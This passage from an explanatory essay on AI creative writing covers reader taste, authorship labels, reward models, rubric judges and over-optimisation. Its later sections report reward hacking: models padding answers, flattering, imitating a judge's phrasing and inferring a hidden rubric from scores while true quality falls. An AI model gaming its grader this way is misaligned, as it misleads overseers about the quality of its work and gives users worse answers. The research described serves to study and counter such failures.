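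The experts may have agreed more because they were better judges, as Hume might have said, or because they had learned the same preferences from similar teachers. They were all between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had attended similar programmes. Writers of another generation or country might agree with each other just as much but reach different verdicts.

The experiment may have been unfair to the human writers as well, since few people do their best work in somebody else's voice, and a 450-word passage can't show whether a writer could sustain a plot. But the AI models were from 2024 and are now well out of date. The results shook many of the writers. One was "pretty horrified" to learn that the passages were entirely AI-generated, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

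Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for differences in taste more directly. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and looked at which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and the other, mostly experts, to variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in feeling. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

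Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups had mostly read different stories. In one dataset, business students preferred the AI's text 58% of the time, but they were comparing a small model with average writers of film synopses. In another, critics and professional writers preferred the AI's story only 2% of the time, but the human stories came from *The New Yorker*. A critic and a student who had read the same stories might have disagreed much less. The two datasets using critics and other professionals also had only 13 readers between them. Chakrabarty and colleagues made a better comparison by having both groups judge the same texts. Their study supports the more modest claim that experts notice and penalise things that general readers don't.

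### Whether it matters who made the work

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested how readers respond to AI poetry in two experiments published in 2024. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate well-known poets including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and asked 1,634 people to read ten poems each, five by a poet and five imitations. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which.

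In the second experiment, 696 other people rated poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. A press release from Nature Asia says those who knew nothing about the authors rated the AI's poems more highly. Whoever the real author was, people told that an AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities than people told that a human had. Porter and Machery suggest readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand.

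The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) disagrees with these readers in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. His opinion is compatible with the results, though, because a banal poem may well be easier to enjoy on a first reading than one by Plath, particularly for someone who seldom reads poetry.

The effect of a label is less clear in fiction. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed each of 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some saw an invented American writer named as the author, some saw Claude named, and some saw no author. The average ratings, on a 1 to 7 scale, were 4.72 for the supposed human, 4.52 for Claude and 4.37 for no author. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment had too few people to detect a small effect reliably.

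The labels did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Readers who saw the human name typically guessed that it had taken about 148 minutes to write, while those who saw Claude's name guessed about 6 minutes. People who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, but this doesn't show that imagining the effort increased their enjoyment, because people may assume that a story they enjoy took longer to write.

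The small average also hides a difference between readers. Those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when they believed Claude had written it, but AI enthusiasts were not. Of the 300 people originally recruited, 43 couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author, and Todasco and Cesare left them out of the analysis.

Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did find a clear effect on judgements of literary style. Authorship labels biased people towards supposedly human work by 13.7 percentage points, and language models by 34.3. Together, the three studies suggest that knowing an AI made something often lowers people's opinion of it, though how much varies with the readers and the material. Any effect on judgements of very short, cheerful stories like Todasco and Cesare's is probably small.

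People also guess who made a work when nobody tells them. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found that viewers couldn't reliably distinguish AI images from human ones. They liked the AI images more overall but gave lower ratings to images they believed were AI-made.

A much larger test took place in late 2024, when the blog Astral Codex Ten published 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers which ones a human had made. The typical reader got 60% right, and the two most popular pictures were both by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. Readers thought a human had made their own favourite picture 76.6% of the time, but other people thought so about the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. This gap appeared for all 50 pictures, including those made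 by AI.

People may enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Readers of the blog named their favourite after judging every picture, so some may have chosen only from the ones they had already decided were human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed the answers of 230 people in Porter and Machery's second experiment, who had rated each poem before guessing its author. For each extra point they gave a poem on the seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written it. This is some evidence that people infer a human author from their own enjoyment, though they may have already guessed the author while reading.

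Even people who disliked AI art often chose it without knowing. Among those with the most negative opinion, 47% of favourites were by AI, compared with 60% among those with the most positive opinion. In every group, at least a third of people chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it. Researchers who want unbiased ratings of AI work usually hide who made it, but these results suggest that they also need to ask raters whether they think a human or an AI made it, and check whether the ratings follow the guesses.

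## Turning human taste into a training signal

In an August 2024 post quoted by Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for telling a joke. Lean's kernel can score a proof, but scoring jokes and stories depends on readers' opinions, which conflict. Researchers have several ways to turn those opinions into numbers.

### One score for each text

The standard method is the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons, turns two scores into a predicted chance that a person will prefer the first answer:

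$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

Nobody tells the model what the scores should be. Training adjusts them to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

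$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. If people choose A 73 times out of 100, a score difference of 1 gives the lowest average loss, and training doesn't change the scores. With enough pairs, the model learns to score texts that nobody has compared, and its scores can serve as the reward for a second model that writes.

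The formula gives each text one score, whoever is reading it. Suppose A is a story in plain prose and B tells the same story in ornate prose. Half the readers prefer A nine times out of ten, and the other half prefer B just as strongly. The share of all choices that go to A is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

so the model learns to give both stories the same score. It would do the same for two stories that nobody could tell apart.

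If the groups are unequal, the larger one gets much more than its share of the stories. Suppose 60% of readers like plain prose. A now wins 58% of the comparisons, and its score is only 0.32 higher than B's. But the writing model receives that extra 0.32 every time it chooses plain prose. If the penalty for drifting from its starting point has a weight of 0.1, a model that used to write both kinds equally often would, in theory, end up writing plain prose about 25 times as often as the other kind. The other 40% of readers would hardly ever get a story they liked.

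In the talk *Ending AI Slop*, Castello Branco (2026), founder of the start-up Taste Labs, advises developers to preserve the preferences that they can't average. For example, they could train a separate reward model for each group of readers, though they would then need to find out which group a new reader belongs to.

### Judges that write out a comparison

A reward model gives no reasons for its scores. A *generative* judge is a language model that writes a critique before its verdict, and a *pairwise* judge compares two texts instead of scoring one alone. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) trained a judge that is both generative and pairwise.

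The researchers started with about 10,000 pairs of Chinese texts for which the company had recorded which text was preferred. For 1,000 of these pairs, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write principles suited to the pair, criticise both texts and score each from 0 to 10. Claude scored the first text higher about 60% of the time, so they showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the 500 pairs where it agreed with the record both times. They used these examples to train another model, Qwen3-32B, to write judgements in the same form.

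Reinforcement learning then improved the new judge. The judge received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and a penalty of 1 for scoring it lower. The reward for a correct verdict was smaller if the two scores were less than two points apart. Judging had in effect become a checkable task, because a program could compare each verdict with the recorded human preference. But the program checked only whether the two agreed, so a judge that reached the same verdict for bad reasons would have received the same reward.

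To train a writer, the researchers had it produce 16 answers to each prompt and picked one at random as the reference. The judge compared each answer with the reference, and the answer received a reward of 1 if it won and −1 if it didn't. The standard therefore rose as the writer improved. If 13 or more of the answers got the same result, the researchers skipped the prompt, since the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

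The new judge was less accurate than an ordinary reward model that the researchers had trained on more data. On two sets of writing pairs, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference 65% and 63% of the time, compared with 58% and 55% for the judge. Yet training with the judge produced a better writing model, which scored 3.84 on the company's own test, while the one trained with the reward model scored 2.83. Some of the lower-scoring model's answers had turned into gibberish early in training. On average, its answers were also about 45% longer and contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. A grader's accuracy on ordinary texts may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in training, where the writing model can find unusual texts that the grader overrates.

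The researchers changed the training algorithm along with the grader, so this experiment doesn't show that the written critiques made the difference. They also trained a writer with each grader, starting from a more capable model, and asked people to compare the two. People preferred the judge's writer on 28 prompts and the reward model's on 18, and had no preference on the other 120. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

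The storytelling judge that matched screenwriters' choices 68% of the time offers better evidence. The screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories without giving reasons, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write them. They kept about 1,400 of its explanations, all from pairs where Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriter regardless of which story came first. The judge therefore learned to give plausible reasons for the screenwriters' choices, which may not be the screenwriters' own.

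An ordinary reward model of the same size matched the screenwriters only 54% of the time, barely above chance. Li and colleagues then trained two writing models that differed only in their grader, and people preferred the one trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time. This is a fairer test than the one in *Writing-Zero*, although a better reward model might have narrowed the difference. They acknowledge that their judge reflects the preferences of the particular people who annotated the stories.

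### Written criteria

A generative judge chooses its own reasons for each pair. Developers who want more control can give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to education and distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. An analytic rubric might have separate marks for plot and style, while an atomic one consists of yes-or-no questions.

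Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. A language model writes a separate list of criteria for each question, and another model judges the answers against the list. For a question about sudden chest pain, the criteria might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance (weight 5), asks about other symptoms (weight 2) and uses plain language (weight 1). One version of the method has the judge decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and then combines the results:

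$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of a criterion, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that mentions the ambulance in plain language but never asks about other symptoms earns 6/8, or 0.75. In the other version, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score.

The second version did best, scoring 0.3194 on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, according to *rubrics as rewards*, Scale AI's summary of the work. A model trained with a judge that gave scores without a rubric reached 0.2489. Scale AI describes the difference as a 28% relative improvement, though it is only 7 points on a scale of 100. HealthBench also marks answers against lists of criteria, so it may favour a model that has learned to satisfy such lists.

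Medical answers suit this method because a doctor can name things that a good answer must include. A rubric for the 3,000-word story requested in the earlier example could include the length, which a program can count. It could also require natural dialogue and a surprising ending that makes sense in hindsight, but judging those takes taste. The rubric replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones. Even if the judge gets them all right, Frank Sibley's objection still applies, because a story could have all the listed qualities and be dull.

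Criteria that suit one kind of writing can also spoil another. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (Breunig, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot had its Kimi K2 model compare pairs of its own answers against rubrics. One of the main criteria favoured "eliminating unnecessary detail". This suits instructions for installing a printer, but in a novel such details may make a character seem real.

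### Adding criteria one at a time

Adding up all the criteria at once also hides where a story failed, since a score of 0.6 could reflect a weak plot or weak dialogue. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces the criteria gradually. It also uses no human raters or stronger judges during training, on the theory that a model can recognise a better story than it can reliably write.

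They first tested whether this generation–verification gap exists for fiction. A model writes $N$ stories from the same prompt, compares every pair and picks the story with the most wins. If $\bar{G}$ is the average quality of a single story and $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ is the average quality of the ones it picks, there is a gap when

$$\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G} > 0$$

The gap appeared even when the model had only two stories to choose from. It grew with the number of stories, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. But GPT-5.2 judged the stories' quality, so the experiment shows that a small model's choices tend to match a large model's. That could also happen if both models rated the same clichés highly.

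During training, a frozen copy of the original model serves as the judge. The writer produces several stories from one prompt, the judge compares every pair on a single criterion, and each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward and the older ones share the other half equally, so with four criteria, each older one has a weight of 1/6. If the writer has begun to exploit the judge's weaknesses on one criterion, most of its reward soon depends on other criteria.

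After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model's stories beat those of the original model 73.9% of the time on a fiction benchmark. Stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric did so 57.5% of the time. The fixed-rubric model stopped improving early, while the first model was still improving after 1,000 steps. But on a second writing benchmark, the two scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3.

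People preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, which is better evidence than another model's verdict. This suggests that the small model could already recognise better stories than it usually wrote. The method can't teach the judge to notice faults it missed at the start, though, because the judge never changes.

### Judges that prefer AI writing

Language models have known biases as judges. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several, including favouring longer answers and their own. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), tested whether such judges can recognise expert writing.

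The researchers took well-written computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from each, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They then showed a judge the two versions in both orders and asked which was better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. Depending on the pairing of writer and judge, the judge chose the AI's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

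Using a rubric made things worse. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write instructions for turning the rest of each paper into a list of criteria. When a model scored the sections against these lists, the AI's version outscored the human's every time. The lists consisted mostly of claims and results that the section should mention. Human authors leave most of these out of an introduction because they appear later in the paper, but the models tended to condense the whole paper into the section, so their versions met more of the criteria.

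The experiment assumes that the human section is better, which isn't always safe. Even trained creative writers have sometimes preferred AI passages, so some of the judges' choices may have been right. But the rubrics favoured the model's section every time, and it is harder to believe that a model always improved on a well-written paper. A model trained with such a grader would learn to write more miniature papers.

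### Graders that favour experts

Meta's researchers built a new grader without asking anyone for new ratings. They assumed that published experts write better than current models, so they paired expert passages with AI versions and treated the expert's as the better one. They started with a prompt that tells a model how to write a rubric for a missing section. They then showed another model, Kimi K2.6, the scores that the human and AI versions received under the resulting rubrics, including where the AI version had scored higher. Kimi revised the prompt to increase the human versions' lead, following instructions to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

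This took seven rounds and only 13 papers, five of which the researchers held back for testing. On those five, the human-written sections at first scored an average of 4.2 points below the AI's on a ten-point scale, then moved ahead in the fourth round and led by 2.76 points in the fifth. The revised rubrics rewarded sections that served their own purpose and left out material that belonged elsewhere.

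A grader built this way might learn to detect AI writing rather than quality. To test for this, the researchers compared GPT-5.6's sections with human papers of different quality. The best-written human papers led by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37. A pure AI detector would probably not have separated the human papers by quality, so the grader seems to measure some kind of quality.

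The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,244 missing sections from 561 papers. After the first round, they built a second set of rubrics to catch the remaining faults and trained the model again on both sets. They built a third set only for testing. The table shows some of the scores GPT-5.6 gave as the judge, with the human originals set to 10. The researchers ranked the writers by their lowest score.

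| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

The trained model ranked first among the AI writers, but it had been trained on two of the three sets. On the third, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5.

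In the second column, eight of the ten AI writers tested scored higher than the humans, even though the researchers had designed those rubrics to favour human writing. This may be because the rubrics targeted one model's faults. Qwen scored only 7.0 on them after its first round of training, compared with 10.4 before any training, so the training had apparently taught it new bad habits. Rubrics that caught those habits could do little to distinguish experts from models that didn't have them.

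The researchers also trained Qwen to continue stories from public-domain books and to write sections of Wikipedia articles, with one round of training for each. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above the next-best model's 6.8. Its score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think the training judge may have been too weak for this task. In a separate test with the improved rubrics, the weakest of four judges still ranked AI writing above the human originals for both stories and Wikipedia articles, so good criteria are evidently not enough if the judge can't tell whether a text meets them.

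The judge's scores also didn't reflect sentence length, which a short program could measure. The human authors' sentences in the story test averaged 17 words, while Qwen's averaged 13 before training and 27 afterwards. When the researchers added a reward for matching human habits such as sentence length and punctuation, Qwen's average fell to 20 words, but its rubric score stayed at 8.2. Readers would probably have noticed the difference.

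### Thirty-eight human judgements

Jason Weston of Meta announced the work on 29 September, a month before the paper came out, writing "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). "Slop" is a common name for bad AI writing. Novaknown pointed out that the claim was based on 38 human judgements, and the paper confirms the number.

In 18 of the comparisons, the paper's authors chose between two AI versions of a section from one of their own papers, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained Qwen's version to the untrained one's 16 times. In the other 20, they chose between story continuations and preferred the trained model's 19 times. The paper calls both "small preliminary" studies.

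If the authors had had no preference, they would have chosen the trained model at least 16 times out of 18 only about once in 1,500 attempts. So despite the small number of judgements, the results are good evidence that they preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's. The main weakness is that they could often have guessed which version was which, even though nobody told them, because they had designed the training and knew that the untrained model tended to write miniature papers and use clichéd similes.

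They also compared the trained model only with its own starting point. No human reader judged it against Claude, GPT-5.6 or the expert originals, so the claim that it writes better than the leading models, or nearly as well as the experts, depends entirely on the rubrics. A convincing test would use outside experts and include the human originals. The story result is especially hard to generalise, since the authors are AI researchers and 20 comparisons can't represent the varied tastes of fiction readers.

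Even if the method works as well as Meta hopes, it can only push a model towards the level of the experts it learns from, because training ends when the rubrics no longer show a gap between human and AI writing. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a model against an automatic grader, stop when higher scores no longer mean better work, and ask experts to comment on a small number of the model's latest outputs. They then update the grader and repeat the process. An expert might recognise a story as better than anything she could write herself, and her comments could teach the grader to reward it.

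## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge

Every automatic grader of writing makes mistakes, including one that experts keep updating. Even a small error rate does a lot of harm when good work is rare, and the rate often grows during training.

### When one candidate in a hundred is good

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI produces a million candidates and 10,000 of them are good. A checker accepts every good candidate and one in a million of the bad ones, while a judge of taste accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones.

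| | Checker | Judge of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates accepted | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Bad candidates accepted | about 1 | 49,500 |
| Share of accepted work that is good | 99.99% | about 15% |

The judge gives the right verdict on about 95% of the candidates, but most of the work it accepts is bad, because bad candidates outnumber good ones 99 to 1. On a harder task, where only one candidate in 10,000 was good, 99% of the work the checker accepted would still be good, compared with less than 0.2% of the work the judge accepted.

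Generating more candidates doesn't help, because the judge then accepts more good and bad ones in the same proportion. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that when developers keep generating answers until one passes a test, wrongly accepted answers limit accuracy no matter how much computing power is used.

More judges would help if their errors were independent. If two judges had to approve, 77% of the accepted work would then be good, and with three it would be 98%. But three judges that all overrate long answers would mostly accept the same bad work. The method in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures a verifier's errors, and allows for correlation between its repeated verdicts, before setting how much to rely on it.

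### Why the error rate rises

The judge's 5% error rate applies to ordinary bad answers, not to the unusual ones that a search for the highest score tends to find. Training goes further than search because it changes what the model produces. If the model happens to write a bad answer that the judge accepts, training makes similar answers more likely. Once half of the bad answers use a trick that always gets them accepted, the judge accepts 52.5% of bad answers instead of 5%, although the judge hasn't changed.

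Optimizing for a judge's score can exploit the judge's weaknesses even if nobody is looking for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly revised an AI agent's instructions to raise its score. Nobody had given the program any information about the judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, but the revisions came to imitate the judge's phrasing because that was an easier way to raise the score than making the work more precise.

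Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the rise directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether each answer met the criteria in a rubric. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to mark as met. All three rejected 39% of the new medical marks at first and 65% by the end of training. For science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%.

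Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 82.9% of the medical criteria, which might have reassured a developer. GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, performed much better. The stronger models rejected 15% to 21% of its new medical marks throughout training, with no upward trend.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Over-optimisation begins when raising a score further lowers the quality it was supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how this happens as a model is optimised harder against a reward model. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models.

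They then had a language model write $n$ answers to a prompt, kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, and looked up the stand-in's score for it. This method is called *best-of-n sampling*. The stand-in's score, $R$, followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and $d$ measures how far choosing the best of $n$ moves the output away from the model's ordinary answers. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much quality improves under light selection, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the small model's faults cancel the improvement. $R$ is measured in standard deviations, with an average answer at 0.

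If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, quality is highest when $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$. This requires $\log n - (n-1)/n = d^2 = 4$, so $n$ is about 147.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True quality, $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten answers. After 147, extra answers make the chosen one worse on average, and with 24 million to choose from, it is no better than an answer picked at random. A developer who saw only the small model's scores would think quality kept rising.

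Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, fitted better, where $d$ is again the distance from the original model. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

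Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in quality. If a score were true quality plus an independent error that followed a bell curve, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, though by less than the difference in scores. For quality to fall, the errors have to be larger or more common among the highest-scoring answers.

### The same curve with newer judges

Gao and colleagues worked with GPT-3, but later researchers have found over-optimisation with newer models and other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), discusses two possible remedies. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round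 helps less than the last. Judges that reason before scoring do better in tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train models against them.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that these studies use different tasks, evaluators and measures, so they are better evidence of a common kind of failure than of one formula that fits every case.

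Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A stricter judge would have given lower scores from the start, so strictness alone doesn't explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

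Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. When they ignored about half, Claude's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Motwani and colleagues tried a similar remedy with fiction. The trained model's win rate against the original rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

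They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept getting better on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Presumably, a model can make a story's plot more coherent at the expense of everything else in the story.

A more accurate judge can't fix a rubric that leaves important things out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model trained on medical questions with the original version, using three leading models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for things an answer should contain, which are easier to list than all the ways an answer can go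 wrong.

Developers may not be able to afford to use three leading models as judges to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compare how likely it was to write those answers with how likely it would have been without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric, the difference shrinks. In all four of their main experiments, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three judges' scores peaked. But developers can't use the signal to detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

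### Longer, more flattering and more alike

Over-optimisation has some recognisable effects on writing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models and language models of the time judged five habits: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a model write two versions of each answer that differed mainly in one habit, then compared the judges' choices with people's. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases.

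The models preferred padded answers to concise ones about 60% of the time. Training against a judge with such a preference can make a model's answers much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote longer and longer answers during training, and these contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Li and colleagues at Meta noticed that models asked for a section of a paper wrote two or three times as much as the human author and tended to score higher for it. They therefore gave the models a target length, but the models then spent much of their reasoning counting words.

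In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, language models chose the flattering version of an answer between 75% and 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Yet *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people do reward flattery, and that whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer. The two findings may be compatible, because people may be less critical of subtler flattery directed at them. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study were reading replies to somebody else, and one of the flattering replies praised the user's "insightful question" about exercise.

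Stock phrases and formats are another easy way to get a high score from a judge. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" regardless of the answer's content. Training can also replace one mannerism with another. In Meta's story experiment, human authors used 0.91 semicolons per 100 words, while the model used 0.15 before training and 1.44 after.

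Outputs also become more alike. Motwani and colleagues found that the variety of a model's word choices fell by about a quarter when they trained it on a fixed rubric, but by only 7% when they kept adding criteria. The fixed-rubric model also repeated itself more and put non-English words into some of its stories. A judge that reads one story at a time can't easily detect similarity between stories, because the tenth story about a lighthouse keeper may be as well written as the first.

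Some of these habits come from people. In the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Reward models can pick up a slight preference like this and exaggerate it. Further training on examples where the better answer lacked the habit reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

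However, correcting one habit may encourage another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so a model that no longer earns a reward for length will exploit another of these features. In the 2024 experiments with direct methods, correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

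A developer might try to keep a judge's criteria secret to stop a model from exploiting them. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can work out a judge's preferences from its scores alone. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored poems against one of five hidden rubrics inspired by the styles of different poets. An agent wrote instructions for a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the poems. The agent could request a limited number of scores and revise its instructions as it went. It then submitted a final set of instructions, which was tested on new topics.

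Some judges were harsher than others, so the researchers put the results on a common scale:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_{\text{blind}}}{S_{\text{visible}} - S_{\text{blind}}}$$

Here $S$ is the average score of the agent's poems, $S_{\text{blind}}$ is the score without any guidance, and $S_{\text{visible}}$ is the score when the rubric is visible. If $S_{\text{blind}}$ were 3 and $S_{\text{visible}}$ were 7, an agent whose poems averaged 6 would get 0.75.

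In one run, Claude Fable 5 could use up to 1,000 scores to learn the preferences of the Milton judge, the hardest of the five. It first tried different styles. Contemporary free verse averaged 3.0, traditional formal verse about 3.4 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It then compared high- and low-scoring poems, guessed which features mattered, added promising ones to its instructions and tested whether removing them lowered the score. It stopped after using 478 scores. Its final instructions averaged 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap between writing blind and writing with the rubric.

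Agents generally did better when they were allowed more scores, but they often left many unused. Fable 5 beat the other agents when scores were scarce. It didn't improve further at the largest budget, where it was roughly level with Opus 4.6.

Keeping a rubric secret therefore offers little protection against an agent that can ask for a few hundred scores, and reinforcement learning usually provides many more. But the rubrics were easier to learn than a reader's taste. They gave partial credit for individual features, so an agent could discover them one by one, whereas a reader may like a feature in one poem and dislike it in another. The experiment also doesn't show whether satisfying the hidden rubric made the poems better or worse, because nobody asked readers for their opinion. An agent that sees only scores can't tell a judge's good taste from its mistakes, so it could learn both equally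 well.

### Faults that people can demonstrate

After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, anyone could run the short proof of False and see that Lean's kernel had a bug. The developers could then check that their corrected kernel rejected that proof.

It is harder to prove that a judge of taste is wrong. Giving a judge two versions of the same answer can show that it prefers lists, but not that the preference is a mistake. Of the five habits Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, reward models agreed with people most about lists, disagreeing about 15% of the time. If most people like lists too, the judge's preference may accurately reflect what they want. A critic who thinks the lists make the writing worse would have to change people's minds.

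A fault that all the judges share may not show up in experiments. In Gao and colleagues' study, a large reward model's score stood for true quality, so the experiment could reveal only those faults in the small reward model that the large one didn't share. If both overrated flattery, for example, both scores would rise as the answers became more flattering, and the graph would show steady improvement.

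Later studies have the same limitation. Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't rule out that their three reference models share weaknesses with the judges they were checking. The reference models agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. That is reassuring about medical facts, but less reassuring about a bias towards long or flattering answers, which people share.

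### Exceptions on both sides

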